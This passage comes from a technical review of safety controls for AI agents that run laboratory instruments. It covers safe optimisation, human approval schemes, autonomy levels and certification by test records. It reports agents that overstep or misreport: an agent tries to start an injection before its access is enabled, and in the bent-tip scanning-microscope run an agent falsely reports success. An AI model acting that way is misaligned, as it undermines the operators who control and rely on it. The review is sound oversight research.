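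|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 ± 1.5 | 8, allowed | Measured: 5 | – |
| 4 | 6 ± 2.5 | 11, refused | 6 ± 1.5 | 9, allowed |
| 5 | 7 ± 3.5 | 14, refused | 7 ± 2.5 | 12, refused |

The expected force at 4 micrometres per second hasn't changed, but the new measurement has made the prediction more certain, so the software may now try that speed. The permitted region grows outwards in this way. Sometimes the software picks a setting at the edge of the region mainly to find out whether the region can grow further.

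The search may never reach the best setting. According to *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), it can find only the best point reachable from the start without passing through unsafe settings. If a medium speed made the scanner resonate and hit the specimen, the software would not discover a good speed beyond it.

Many laboratories use constrained Bayesian optimisation, which is more permissive than safe Bayesian optimisation. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) explains that the constrained version requires only the final answer to respect the limits, while the safe version requires every trial to do so with high probability. The constrained version typically multiplies a setting's expected benefit by the probability that it is acceptable. A setting with an expected benefit of 10 and an even chance of failure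 therefore scores 5, and is chosen over a setting with an expected benefit of 4 that is 99% certain to be acceptable. This is sensible if a failure wastes an hour, but not if it breaks a lens. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) therefore recommends excluding known dangers, such as instrument limits and unsafe temperatures, before the search begins.

### How much one measurement reveals about its neighbours

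The uncertainty σ depends on how smoothly the software assumes the force to vary. In a common version of the model, the correlation between two settings a distance *d* apart is

k = exp(−*d*² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ is called the length scale. One precise measurement reduces the uncertainty at distance *d* to √(1 − k²) of its original value. If the whole range of a setting runs from 0 to 1, the uncertainty at a distance of 0.2 falls to 80% with a length scale of 0.2, but to 38% with a length scale of 0.5. The second model is much more confident, although it has no more data.

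Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) show the danger with synthetic data in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*. With a length scale of 0.5, the software misjudged the safe region after its first measurement and then tried an unsafe setting. They recommend plotting the predicted safe region so that someone who knows the machine can check it and shorten the length scale if the region looks too wide.

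The choice of β is also less rigorous than the formula suggests. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, reports that most practical applications set β to a constant such as 2 or 3. Mathematicians have derived values that guarantee safety, but these are often very conservative and depend on facts about the system that users rarely know. A constant chosen by rule of thumb still makes the software cautious, but often without the guarantee.

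The review also describes a method that doesn't rely on σ for safety. If the force can change by at most *L* for each unit of the setting, and the measurement error is at most *E*, then a measured force *y* shows that every setting within a distance *d* is safe as long as

*y* + *E* + *L d* < limit.

If the force limit is 10 nanonewtons, the scan might measure 5 nanonewtons with an error of at most 0.5. If the force changes by at most 2 nanonewtons for each extra micrometre per second, the scan could safely speed up by just under 2.25 micrometres per second. The weak point is that somebody has to estimate this maximum rate of change, *L*, from a simulation or from earlier tests.

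### Tests on particle accelerators

The best evidence comes from particle accelerators. They have many settings that drift. Sensors along the machine measure how much of the beam is lost, and an interlock stops the beam if a reading passes its limit.

Kirschner and colleagues tested several methods on a proton accelerator at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. The software adjusted magnets to reduce total beam loss while keeping 224 sensor signals below their limits. In a test at low beam intensity with five magnets, Nelder–Mead, a standard search method, triggered an interlock at step 12, and Bayesian optimisation without safety limits triggered one at step 19. The versions with safety limits triggered none. One of them, which also limited the size of each change, reduced losses faster than any other method tested.

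The results were less clear at full intensity, with a beam of more than a megawatt and 16 magnets. The version that had done best at low intensity completed two runs without an interruption, but a safe version that searched one magnet at a time triggered an interlock after 110 steps. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that the configuration was the cause. It used only the highest of the 224 signals, which can change abruptly when a different sensor becomes the highest, and it left no margin for noisy readings. The low-intensity test used a later configuration with a 10% margin.

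In all these tests, interlocks could stop the beam if the software made a mistake, so a failure meant restarting the machine rather than damaging it. Safe optimisation made the interlocks trip less often but did not replace them. Each method was run only once or twice, which is too few runs to estimate how often it would fail.

*Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* (Kato and Mitsuka, 2025) describes a simpler approach used at SuperKEKB, a Japanese particle collider. The software adjusted three settings that determine how new particles enter the ring. It searched a small region around the current settings, moved the region to the best point it had found and searched again, changing the settings in tiny steps. In 12 days of test use, it never caused the safety system to dump the beam. On one day, the share of injected beam that the ring kept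 rose from 54.5% to 68.4%, which helped the collider set a new record. The improvement was larger than normal fluctuations on six of the 12 days.

This software had no model of the stray radiation that triggers a beam dump. Its safety depended on experienced operators, who had worked out how large a region it could search.

Settings that were safe last month may not be safe today. In November 2026, Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues measured how old data affected the tuning of an accelerator at Los Alamos (*Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE*). They tuned seven settings of the electric fields that accelerate the particles, starting each run with a model built from simulations, past measurements or both.

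| Age of the past measurements | Highest beam loss in the first phase, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| Up to one week | 1.06 times |
| Up to one month | 1.13 to 1.17 times |
| Up to three months | 1.23 times |

All the runs eventually reduced the losses by about a quarter, but the runs that used older data increased them first. The three-month model would probably have tripped an interlock set at 20% above the starting loss. Leon and colleagues ran each version only once, and they note that only limits on step size and overall range kept the search safe.

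Software can give old measurements less weight or delete them. But a safe optimiser that deletes its measurements loses the evidence that most of its permitted region is safe, so it has to start again from a setting that people still trust.

### Slowing down near the danger

A control barrier function is a rule for movement. If *h* is the distance to danger, the rule requires

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

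so the distance may shrink only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. With α = 0.5 per second, a tip 100 nanometres from a surface may approach at 50 nanometres per second, but a tip 10 nanometres away may approach at only 5. If the tip always moves as fast as the rule permits, the gap after a time *t* is

*h*(*t*) = *h*(0) exp(−α*t*).

Suppose a probe approaches a surface at a speed that, each second, equals half its remaining distance. It takes 4.6 seconds to go from 100 nanometres to 10, and in theory it never touches the surface. A fixed speed limit of 5 nanometres per second would be just as safe at 10 nanometres, but the probe would take 18 seconds to cover the same distance.

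*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for automated laboratories, puts this rule in a filter between the AI and the motors. The filter changes each command as little as possible. A command to move at 20 nanometres per second passes unchanged at a distance of 100 nanometres, but at 10 nanometres the filter reduces the speed to 5 nanometres per second. The same method can handle several dangers at once, such as temperature, pressure and collisions, if each has its own *h*.

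The guarantee assumes that the controller measures and corrects the motion continuously. If it updated the speed only every two seconds, a tip that started with a gap of 100 nanometres would close it before the next correction. A language model often takes longer than that to choose an action, so the filter has to run in a fast controller. The filter would be little help with an STM's coarse positioner, because a single step can be longer than the gap. Because laboratory commands come in separate steps, *Safe-SDL* adds a procedure in which the software reserves the equipment, simulates the change and checks the result before it executes the command.

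The controller also has to know *h*. An STM's tunnelling current is ten billion times weaker one nanometre beyond the working distance, so the controller can't use it to tell whether the surface is 10 or 100 nanometres away. The filter would need another way of measuring the distance.

*Safe-SDL* presents a design and includes no experiments of its own, leaving results from real laboratories to future versions. In its main example, an AI proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The system rejects the plan because a simulation predicts that the temperature would reach 300 °C, and the AI instead adds the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. The paper calls this a documented case but gives no measurements from it.

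In *Experimental Safe Extremum Seeking for Accelerators*, Williams, Scheinker and colleagues (2023) tested a barrier rule on expensive hardware, an accelerator at Los Alamos whose beam can burn a hole in its own pipe. Their software varies each setting slightly at a different frequency and works out from the response which direction improves the beam and which reduces the danger. It then adjusts the settings to improve the beam, but changes direction if they are approaching the safety limit too fast.

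In the test, the software controlled three steering magnets. The safety limit was about 0.5 milliamperes of current striking a collimator, a block that trims the edge of the beam. When the researchers deliberately spoiled the magnet settings, the software restored the beam and brought the current on the collimator back to about the limit. Unlike safe Bayesian optimisation, which needs a safe starting point, this method can recover from an unsafe one.

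Williams and colleagues call the result "practical" safety, because the small variations may cross the limit. They advise setting the limit with some margin and keeping a separate system that shuts off the beam. In simulations, they also tried the common shortcut of subtracting a penalty for danger from the score that the software maximises. Whether the beam stayed within its limit depended on the size of the penalty, and there was no way to know the right size beforehand.

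### From accelerators to microscopes

Bayesian optimisation already tunes electron microscopes. *Emittance Minimization for Aberration Correction II* (2024) describes software that adjusts the microscope using the beam-quality estimate from Ma and colleagues' neural network, and *Towards Self-Optimizing Electron Microscope* (2026) balances several measures of quality at once. A bad lens correction mostly blurs the image, so this tuning has little need for a learned safety limit. Microscope trials of safe Bayesian optimisation or control barrier functions are hard to find. Outside accelerators, engineers have tested these methods on systems such as quadcopters and walking robots, and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) tests a new safe method on a motorised pendulum.

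An AFM would probably be the easiest microscope to start with, because the bending of the cantilever directly measures the force, and a slow, gentle scan is a reasonable safe start on most specimens. There is also a practical need to limit the number of scans. Mandal and colleagues tuned their AFM's feedback with a genetic algorithm, which tries groups of settings and combines the best ones. With three settings in each of 15 generations, it may need up to 45 scans, and they warn that too much scanning can wear out the tip. But the force does not always change smoothly, because close to the surface, attraction can overcome the stiffness of the cantilever and make the tip snap into contact.

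Models that expect similar settings to produce similar results are much less suited to conditioning the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope (STM). In one run by Cheng and colleagues, a voltage pulse left the tip with several points, and the next pulse sharpened it. Such a model can't learn a useful safety limit from data like this.

The spots in a crystal's diffraction pattern usually fade as the beam damages the crystal, so software could increase the exposure until the fading began. But because the damage accumulates, the model would have to include the total dose, or the software could explore on a part of the specimen that nobody needs. A fragile new material may have no known safe starting dose, because a dose low enough to be harmless may produce an image too noisy to use.

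A stage collision gives no warning before the holder touches the lens, so the software has nothing to learn the limit from. A laboratory still needs fixed limits on stage movements, based on the actual clearances.

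## When should a person approve, and how can software earn more access?

Fixed limits define in advance what the software may do without approval. A person can decide when an experiment needs something the limits don't cover or when a result looks wrong. A laboratory can have someone approve every command, only the sensitive steps, or a whole series of measurements (a campaign) at once, with software keeping the campaign within set limits.

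### How often to ask

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* describes an agent at the University of Toronto that ran an LC-MS instrument, which separates a liquid mixture and identifies its molecules by mass. In its main experiment, the agent made 465 tool calls and submitted 31 injections, each a measurement of one sample. A person approving every tool call would therefore have had 15 times as many approvals to make as a person approving only the injections.

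| What a person approves | Approvals needed |
|---|---|
| Every tool call | 465 |
| Every injection | 31 |
| The whole campaign | 1 |

At half a minute each, 465 approvals would take nearly four hours, and someone would have to be there to give them. The researcher once sent no message for almost eight and a half hours, and in that time the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. If each injection had needed approval, the instrument would have been idle for most of that period.

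Mandal and colleagues decided against human review of risky actions in AILA for this reason, because people's response time would become the bottleneck. If a measurement takes a time *m* and each approval a time *w*, the instrument works for only

*m* / (*m* + *w*)

of the time. A wait of five minutes costs a quarter of the output if each measurement takes 15 minutes, and half of it if each takes five. Mandal and colleagues accept that review might make the system more robust, and leave it to future work. Their own solution, which reserves critical operations for trained people, also makes the experiment wait whenever it needs one of those operations. Their objection is strong against approving every command but much weaker against asking rarely.

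People who get many approval requests may stop reading them. If one request in 500 is dangerous, someone who gets 100 a day has to spot one dangerous request among 499 harmless ones each working week. They could plausibly miss it, but measurements of this from laboratories are hard to find. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* asserts that decisions get worse over long shifts at large facilities, but gives no data.

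Complete logs could supply the missing evidence. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) kept every message between one scientist and a team of agents that ran X-ray experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory for more than 50 hours. Language models then used the messages to identify who had proposed, decided and corrected what, and people independently labelled samples for comparison. About half of all decisions drew on another participant's input, and 59% to 68% of error corrections involved more than one participant. The participants include the agents, so these figures don't show how much the scientist contributed. But a laboratory could use similar logs to count how often a person changes or refuses a request, and to measure how quickly they respond. If someone has approved 400 requests in a row within two seconds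 each, the approvals probably add very little.

### Asking only about key decisions

ADAM (Autonomous Decision-Making Agent for Material Experimentation) is a multi-agent system for electron microscopy. According to Lim and colleagues, its agents get operating documentation and a restricted set of safe microscope controls, and a person checks the key decisions. Wang and colleagues' filter at Duke similarly refers a program to a person only when the limits can't determine whether to allow it.

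When a person should approve depends largely on which decisions count as key, and Lim and colleagues don't list the key decisions for ADAM. Cost and whether the experiment can be repeated both help identify them. Moving the beam to a new area is routine on a specimen with thousands of similar particles. But if the specimen has only one good area and the beam damages it, the same move deserves a person's attention.

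The person approving a request must also be able to judge it. Wall and colleagues still consider a human in the loop important for their TEM agent, and note that operators gain experience only by running a microscope manually. Someone who has only approved requests may not recognise a bad focus or an unsafe tilt, so a laboratory that automates its routine work should still let people practise operating instruments manually.

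### Pausing at checkpoints

*PACE-SIMS* (Ievlev, Hare and colleagues, 2026) combines approval beforehand with planned pauses. Secondary ion mass spectrometry (SIMS) fires ions at a surface and weighs the charged fragments that come off. This destroys the spot, so nobody can repeat a bad measurement there.

At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a researcher and an agent based on Claude Opus 5 spent 20 to 30 minutes planning a study. The researcher checked whether the proposed measurements would answer the scientific question. The agent then turned the plan into a program. The researcher reviewed the program, starting with its safety limits, and then launched the run by hand.

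A state machine, ordinary software that carries out the plan step by step, operated the instrument. At each checkpoint it waited for the agent to choose one of four actions:

- accept the measurement and go on
- correct a setting by a fixed formula and measure again at a spare location
- repeat the measurement once at a spare location, with the same settings
- stop and wait for a person.

The plan determines where the checkpoints go. This study had one after every measurement. For a material that changes over time, Ievlev and colleagues would put the checkpoint after the whole series, because a pause between measurements could spoil the experiment.

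They tested the system on four tungsten oxide films without telling the agent which was which. The plan called for 50 to 60 data points through each film and assumed that one sputtering time, the time spent removing material between data points, would suit all four. The second film gave only 48 points. The correction formula is

new setting = old setting × measured / target,

so with a target of 55 points, the agent would shorten the sputtering time by about 13%. It had to make a correction for each of the last three films. The researcher had approved the faulty assumption along with the rest of the plan, and the checkpoints caught it as soon as there were data to check.

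The ion gun also failed during a measurement of the first film. The agent repeated the measurement at a spare location, where the signal was about 30% too low. It concluded that the fault was persistent and stopped, which saved the remaining spare locations. An operator realigned the gun, and the run resumed 13 minutes after the failed measurement ended. People spent 40 minutes on the 8.1-hour run, and nobody intervened in its last 6.7 hours. The agent ranked the films correctly, and its inferred sputtering rates agreed with separate AFM measurements to about 1%.

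This is a very good result for one human decision in 35 measurements, but it was lucky that the fault came within the first hour and a half, when an operator was evidently close by. If it had come at three in the morning, the run might have waited until someone arrived for work. Waiting is also unsafe on some machines. Penkov's sputtering system, for example, left its gas flowing when a fault interrupted a recipe.

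Most of the agent's decisions didn't need a language model. Ievlev and colleagues later wrote an ordinary program that reproduced the run's decisions from the recorded data. They argue that the agent was worth using because it diagnosed a fault that nobody had written a rule for. They tested only one instrument and one kind of film, and they warn that an agent's judgement may vary from run to run.

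### Approving a campaign in advance

The Toronto agent had more freedom. The researcher stated the requirements, and the agent drafted limits covering the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the permitted samples. The researcher approved these limits once and separately switched on the agent's access. The agent then chose and submitted measurements without further approval, but it could not change the limits.

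In both this system and PACE-SIMS, the agent drafts the limits that later restrict it. A reviewer can easily spot a number that looks too high, but a missing limit is harder to notice. A standard list of limits for each instrument would help the reviewer see at once that, for example, the draft sets no maximum volume.

The campaign tested six oxidising mixtures, each in four amounts, for turning the chemical p-toluidine into a dye. With four controls, that made 28 samples. Potassium permanganate was clearly the best, and the next three mixtures produced about 7% to 8% as much dye. A separate analysis of the same data gave similar figures. The agent also flagged two samples that had probably never reached the instrument properly.

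The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's requests. Most were duplicates or conflicts over an instrument already in use, and none seems to have been dangerous. Once, the agent tried to start an injection before the researcher had enabled its access. The software blocked the attempt, and the agent posted a request for the researcher instead. Nobody tested the emergency stop.

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went straight into the campaign record without a new approval. This did no harm here, but researchers often change their minds, and if the official way to make a change is missing or slow, they will find another that may have no checks.

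Because the agent measured every sample, the campaign didn't show how well the agent chooses under a tight limit, so the researchers replayed the stored data to it in 23 simulated campaigns. It found the best sample in all 14 campaigns with a limit of eight or more injections, typically at about the seventh injection. A random order, which is a weak baseline, took an average of 14.5. In the one campaign that allowed 28 injections, the agent worked through the samples in sequence and reached the best one at the 21st. The number of injections that a person approves can therefore change how an agent searches as well as when it has to stop.

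### Levels of autonomy at large facilities

*Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, from January 2026, proposes a six-level system for software to earn access at shared X-ray and neutron facilities. Visiting researchers often get only 48 to 96 hours on an instrument, which is too little time to train software there, so the software has to work safely on arrival.

| Level | What the software does | What people do |
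|---|---|---|
| 0. Manual | Nothing on its own | Run the experiment |
| 1. Scripted | Follows a fixed list, even if the specimen fails | Write the list and interpret the data |
| 2. Reflexive | Adjusts settings from a simple reading, as in autofocus | Decide what to measure |
| 3. Heuristic | Looks for chosen features within approved conditions | Take over outside those conditions |
| 4. Supervisory | Plans work across many samples | Can veto major changes |
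| 5. Autonomous | Forms and tests its own hypotheses | Nothing during the experiment |

These levels describe how much the software decides, whereas permission tiers describe which operations it may use. The proposal calls Level 5 an unacceptable risk at shared facilities. It would at first allow Level 4 only for predictable work, such as mapping a sample. Experiments that might fail in unknown ways would stay at Level 3, with a person checking.

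Some decisions are too fast for anyone to approve. If a crack grows at a speed *v* and the images show details of size *d*, the picture changes noticeably in a time

*t* = *d* / *v*.

For a crack growing at one micrometre per second and details of 0.1 micrometres, *t* is a tenth of a second. The proposal calls for the software to react ten times faster, in a hundredth of a second, so a person has to approve such an experiment beforehand.

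Before being allowed to change any setting on the real instrument, software would have to pass a test in a virtual beamline, a digital twin that simulates the instrument's physics, movements and failures. To pass, it would have to collect useful data without causing a collision or losing the beam, and fall back to a safe mode when the experiment stops matching its predictions. The paper is a proposal and does not report any software that has taken the test.

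It also suggests who should pay if certified software damages something. The facility would look up the probability *P* that its simulator had given to the accident and calculate

surprise = −ln *P*.

A collision with a predicted chance of 20% has a surprise of 1.6, and one with a predicted chance of one in a million has a surprise of 13.8. If the threshold were 7, the user would be liable for the first collision because they ignored a clear warning, and the facility would be liable for the second because its simulator was misleading. This rule rewards a facility for making its simulator predict accidents everywhere. It is also hard to reconcile with another part of the proposal, which blames the facility whenever its hardware fails to reject an unsafe command.

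### What a clean test record proves

Suppose software completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean record would be

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer for a large *n* is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

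The laboratory can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. The table assumes that each trial on a real instrument takes 11 minutes, which was the average in the first half of the PACE-SIMS run. It also assumes ten copies of a simulator, each taking one minute per trial.

| Clean trials | Failure rate below | Time on the instrument | Time in the simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
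| 30 | 1 in 10 | 5.5 hours | 3 minutes |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 2.3 days | 30 minutes |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 23 days | 5 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 229 days | 2 days |

If one trial fails, a laboratory would need about 4,700 trials in total, instead of 3,000, to support the same limit of 1 in 1,000. If the laboratory then fixes the fault, it is testing different software and should start counting again.

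The trials also have to resemble the full range of real work. Repeating the same scan 3,000 times from the same starting point proves little more than running it once. The limit applies only to failures that the simulator can produce, which may not include those caused by wear.

Even tests on real equipment may be a poor guide to new tasks. Johnson and Abshire (2026), in *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, tested agents for X-ray microscopes at the manufacturer ZEISS. They ran 105 versions of the agent on selections from 53 tests. The versions differed in language model, number of cooperating agents and other settings. They also trained a statistical model to predict which runs would pass. It ranked a passing run above a failing one about 78% of the time for new versions on familiar tests, but only 55% of the time for tests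 it had never seen, where guessing would give 50%.

The selected agent went on to scan several real samples successfully, but the test results couldn't show which version would do best at an unfamiliar job. A certificate should therefore list the tasks it covers, and a facility should be wary of relying on it for others.

The number of trials needed depends on how serious a failure would be. After 30 clean approaches with an AFM in open air, the crash rate is probably below 1 in 10. If a new probe takes ten minutes to fit, the average loss is probably at most a minute per approach, which many laboratories would accept. But if a stage collision costs $200,000, the average loss could still be $200 per trial even after 3,000 clean trials. Testing alone can justify giving software access to operations where failures are minor, but where they are serious, a laboratory also needs limits that make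 the failure physically difficult.

After the simulator, a sensible next step is to let the software propose commands on the real instrument while a person approves each one. Approving every command is tedious, but doing it for a few days lets the laboratory count how often the person has to correct something. The laboratory can then drop the approvals for one operation at a time.

### When the model changes

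A clean record applies only to the software that produced it, so if the laboratory switches to a new language model, the count of clean runs, *n*, strictly speaking goes back to zero. The new model will often be better on average, but that is weak evidence of how it will perform on a particular instrument. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored well on written tests but did not do as well operating AILA's microscope.

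Changes to other parts of the system can matter too. In Johnson and Abshire's tests, systems with two agents more often exceeded their limits on time or number of calls, while single agents more often skipped a tool the test expected them to use. Mandal and colleagues found that rewording a request could determine whether GPT-4o finished a task or only part of it. A permission should therefore name the model version, the instructions, the tools and the reference documents, and it should lapse if any of them changes. Many models run on a provider's servers and may change without anyone in the laboratory noticing, so the laboratory should choose a fixed, dated version if the provider offers one.

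After a change, the software could keep permission to read existing data but lose permission to act until it passes the simulator tests again. With ten simulators, this might take an afternoon. Johnson and Abshire consider their tests well suited to catching faults introduced by an update. The software should then work on the real instrument under supervision for a short period.

Experience on real hardware is much slower to rebuild. At 20 approaches a day, 3,000 clean approaches take 150 days, so a laboratory that changed models every three months would never reach 3,000 with any one model. It could keep an older model longer, or accept a weaker guarantee for operations whose failures do little damage. It could also have the agent write an ordinary program for each routine task, as Claude did for QuEra's laser. Once people have tested and approved such a program, it can keep its permission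 through model updates, as long as nobody changes the program or the hardware it controls.

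## What can still go wrong when every command is allowed?

Even when a program sends only commands that people have approved, the same command can have different effects on different days. Tip conditioning on a scanning tunneling microscope (STM) is an extreme example, because a voltage pulse within all the set limits may sharpen the tip or ruin it. Cheng and colleagues at Boston College gave language-model agents the task of tip conditioning in July 2026 and described both the failures and the successes.

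In an earlier study, *Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy in-situ Tip Conditioning through Machine Learning*, Rashidi and Wolkow (2018) trained a neural network to recognise a bad tip from its images of hydrogen-coated silicon. Their software then repaired the tip by pressing it into the surface in a controlled way. Such a program can deal with the kinds of fault covered by its training data. Cheng and colleagues also wanted to see what an agent does when something else is wrong.

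### How the operator restricted the agent

Quailbot, the software around the agent, reads its permitted settings and actions from a file that the operator writes. According to PyPI's *Quailbot*, a documentation page for an earlier release, new capabilities can be added only in a separate calibration program, so the agent can't give itself any during a run.

The agent can always read data, but Quailbot blocks and logs any command that changes something unless the operator has switched such commands on. One switch covers all of them, so once a run has started, the operator's list is the main restriction. The operator also chooses which measurements, such as a live image, Quailbot takes after each change.

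The agent also went through a supervised training period. At first it had to ask permission before acting. The operator watched the microscope's screen, corrected mistakes, and taught the agent to pulse the tip, to "shake" it (tap it repeatedly against the surface) and to tell a dirty surface from a bad tip. The agent saved what it learned in a memory that eventually held 40 entries. According to one entry, a certain sequence of motor steps is safe on this sample but dangerous on another.

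Some of the lessons would have been hard to write as limits. In its last supervised run, the agent raised a setting gradually to the level needed for shaking. Gradual changes are usually safer, but this one made each shake last far longer than the agent had planned, and the operator had to step in. A limit on step size, like the one in Fermilab's accelerator controls, would have forced the agent to make this mistake.

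### The runs

The sample was a crystal of iron telluride at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. A sharp tip shows the crystal's regular rows of atoms, which a Fourier transform (a calculation that picks out repeating patterns) turns into four bright peaks. Cheng and colleagues scored each image by how far the peaks stood out,

score = ¼ Σ (*S*ᵢ − *B*) / *D*,

where *S*ᵢ is the strength of peak *i*, *B* the median background and *D* the typical variation of that background. Before the runs, the images scored between 20.7 and 41.6.

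| Situation | What a person did during the run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spoiled tip, healthy motor | Nothing | Success in 70.8 minutes, score 295.4 |
| Different tip, jammed motor, agent told of the jam | Nothing | Success in 116 minutes, score 79.5 |
| Same jam and instructions, smaller model | Sent one message to resume | Failure |
| Bent tip, agent not told | Rejected a false report of success, later took over | Failure, also for the human expert |
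| Straight tip, dirty surface | Rotated the sample after the agent gave up | Failure after 222 minutes, then success in 29 |
| Jammed motor, agent not told at first | Explained the jam and raised the motor voltage | Success |

The first two runs used gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5, and the smaller model was gpt-5.4-mini. Two unattended successes are impressive for a job that can take an expert hours, but they are a small sample. Even if these were the only two attempts, they would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 22%, because at that rate two attempts would both succeed about 5% of the time. All the runs were done in one laboratory, on one microscope and one kind of crystal.

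A human expert decided afterwards which tips were good enough, using the score only as an aid. The bent tip scored 46.0 when the expert used it, higher than any of the starting images, but was still unusable. The agent's own verdict could not replace the expert's either, because it reported success too early in the bent-tip run.

In the second run, one pulse left the tip with several points and the next sharpened it. A rule that stopped the run as soon as the image got worse would have prevented the sharpening pulse. The finished tip had also become sensitive to magnetism, which nobody had asked for, so its images showed an extra pattern from the crystal's magnetic order. This is useful for studying magnetism, but someone who assumed the tip was ordinary might mistake the pattern for an arrangement of atoms.

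The permissions left much to the agent's judgement, as the comparison with the smaller model illustrates. With information that the motor was jammed, claude-opus-5 made four short moves of 200 to 500 steps and checked the result after each. Given identical instructions, gpt-5.4-mini began with moves of 200 and 500 steps but then repeatedly ordered moves of 1,000 to 3,000. Each model had only one run, so chance may explain part of the difference.

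### A bent tip, a dirty surface and a stuck motor

Cheng and colleagues deliberately bent a tungsten tip, as can happen by accident when someone loads a tip into the vacuum chamber, and did not tell the agent. The agent eventually produced a stable tip, but the tip still couldn't show the rows of atoms. The agent also detected that the current kept jumping to 3 nanoamperes, even over completely smooth areas. Such jumps normally mean that the tip is touching the sample. The agent identified a persistent second point on the tip as a possible cause, tried every action it was allowed to take, and stopped.

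The agent never worked out that the tip was bent, but it may not have had the information to do so. The expert who took over knew about the bend and still couldn't repair the tip. The bend is obvious, however, in a photograph taken through an ordinary optical microscope.

With a new, straight tip, the agent improved the images but found impurities everywhere it could reach, and it recommended replacing or reshaping the tip. The operator instead turned the sample by 120 degrees, a mechanical adjustment that no software can make, and the agent finished in 29 minutes with a single mild shake. The tip had probably been nearly good enough already. Following the agent's advice would have meant discarding a usable tip and might have meant spending days fitting another. A wrong diagnosis can therefore waste equipment and time even when the agent has no permission to act on it.

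The third surprise was a real fault. The coarse motor, which carries the tip to fresh areas, jammed, and at first nobody told the agent. The agent detected something odd, guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal onto its mounting glue, and ordered longer moves. Later it inferred that the number of steps it had ordered didn't show how far the motor had gone.

Longer moves are a natural response to a motor that seems to do too little, but they are risky if the motor suddenly comes free. If each step is 50 nanometres when the motor works properly, a command for 3,000 steps would move the tip 150 micrometres, perhaps past the edge of the crystal. This could happen even though the operator's list of permitted actions included every step.

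### The control that was withheld

Raising the drive voltage is a common remedy for a jammed motor of this kind. The microscope's software can change the voltage, but the operator had disabled that control for the agent as a safety measure. After telling the agent about the jam, the operator raised the voltage from 170 to 180 volts and let the run continue.

The agent then ordered three moves of 2,000 steps each. Later analysis of the images showed that the 6,000 steps had shifted the view by about 6.5 nanometres, or roughly a thousandth of a nanometre per step. So the extra voltage did not free the motor at once, although the agent eventually delivered a good tip.

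Withholding the voltage control meant that the agent could not try the usual remedy unless someone was there to apply it. Access alone would probably not have helped in this case, though, because the agent thought it was on glue and had no reason to raise the voltage. In the run where it knew about the jam from the start, it succeeded without the control.

A laboratory could also restrict higher voltages without banning them. It could let the agent request a higher voltage but set a ceiling in the controller to protect the motor. To limit the damage if the motor came free, the laboratory could allow only short test moves until an image confirms that the motor is moving normally again.

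### Why the settings don't determine the result

Cheng and colleagues distinguish public states, which the instrument reports, from hidden states, which matter but which it doesn't report. The voltage is public, and the arrangement of the last few atoms on the tip is hidden. If *a* is the command and *z* the hidden state, the result is

*y* = f(*a*, *z*).

A range check tests only the command *a*, so it can guarantee a safe result only if every command in the range is harmless in every state *z* the instrument might be in. Such a range may exist for moving a lightly loaded stage within its clearances. In tip conditioning, a pulse strong enough to repair a bad tip can also spoil a good one, so limits can keep the damage small but can't prevent it.

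Hidden states also affect much larger machines. In *Adaptive Control of Scientific Instruments with Nonstationary Responses through Multimodal Agents*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned ion sources for a fusion device in China that heats its plasma with beams of fast atoms. In three consecutive shots with identical settings, the current was 41.54 amperes, then zero, then 33.65. The electrode surfaces and the vacuum change from shot to shot, and nobody can fully measure or reset their condition.

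Shi and colleagues note that safe Bayesian optimisation doesn't address this kind of hidden drift. Trial and error is also slow, because each shot takes three to five minutes, and a bad shot can cause an electrical breakdown.

The agent reviews the last ten shots, retrieves the five most relevant entries from past cases and manuals, and proposes the next settings without trying to estimate the hidden state. A separate program then checks the range of each setting and the size of the change, and refuses combinations in regions where breakdowns have occurred before. It also requires the voltage that holds back stray electrons to be 4% to 10% of the accelerating voltage, or 1,600 to 4,000 volts when the accelerating voltage is 40,000.

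The agent ran 409 shots on five ion sources and got a beam in 86.8% of them. An operator watched throughout but didn't approve each shot. The result shows that an agent can work with an instrument whose response keeps changing. But the success rate measures only how often the agent got a beam, so it is little evidence of how much damage the checks prevented. The list of forbidden regions may also go out of date, because settings that caused a breakdown on dirty electrodes might be harmless on clean ones, and vice versa.

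### A calibration error that broke no rule

Hidden states can also spoil results without endangering hardware. *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at MIT that studied single defects in diamond. Each defect acts as a tiny magnetic sensor and responds to microwaves at a particular frequency, called its resonance. As with the trapped-ion filter at Duke, an ordinary program checked each of the agent's requests against fixed rules before it reached the equipment.

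The agent first had to find the resonance. It then ran a Ramsey measurement, which sends two microwave pulses with a pause between them. As the pause gets longer, the signal oscillates at the frequency

*f* = |Δ + δ|,

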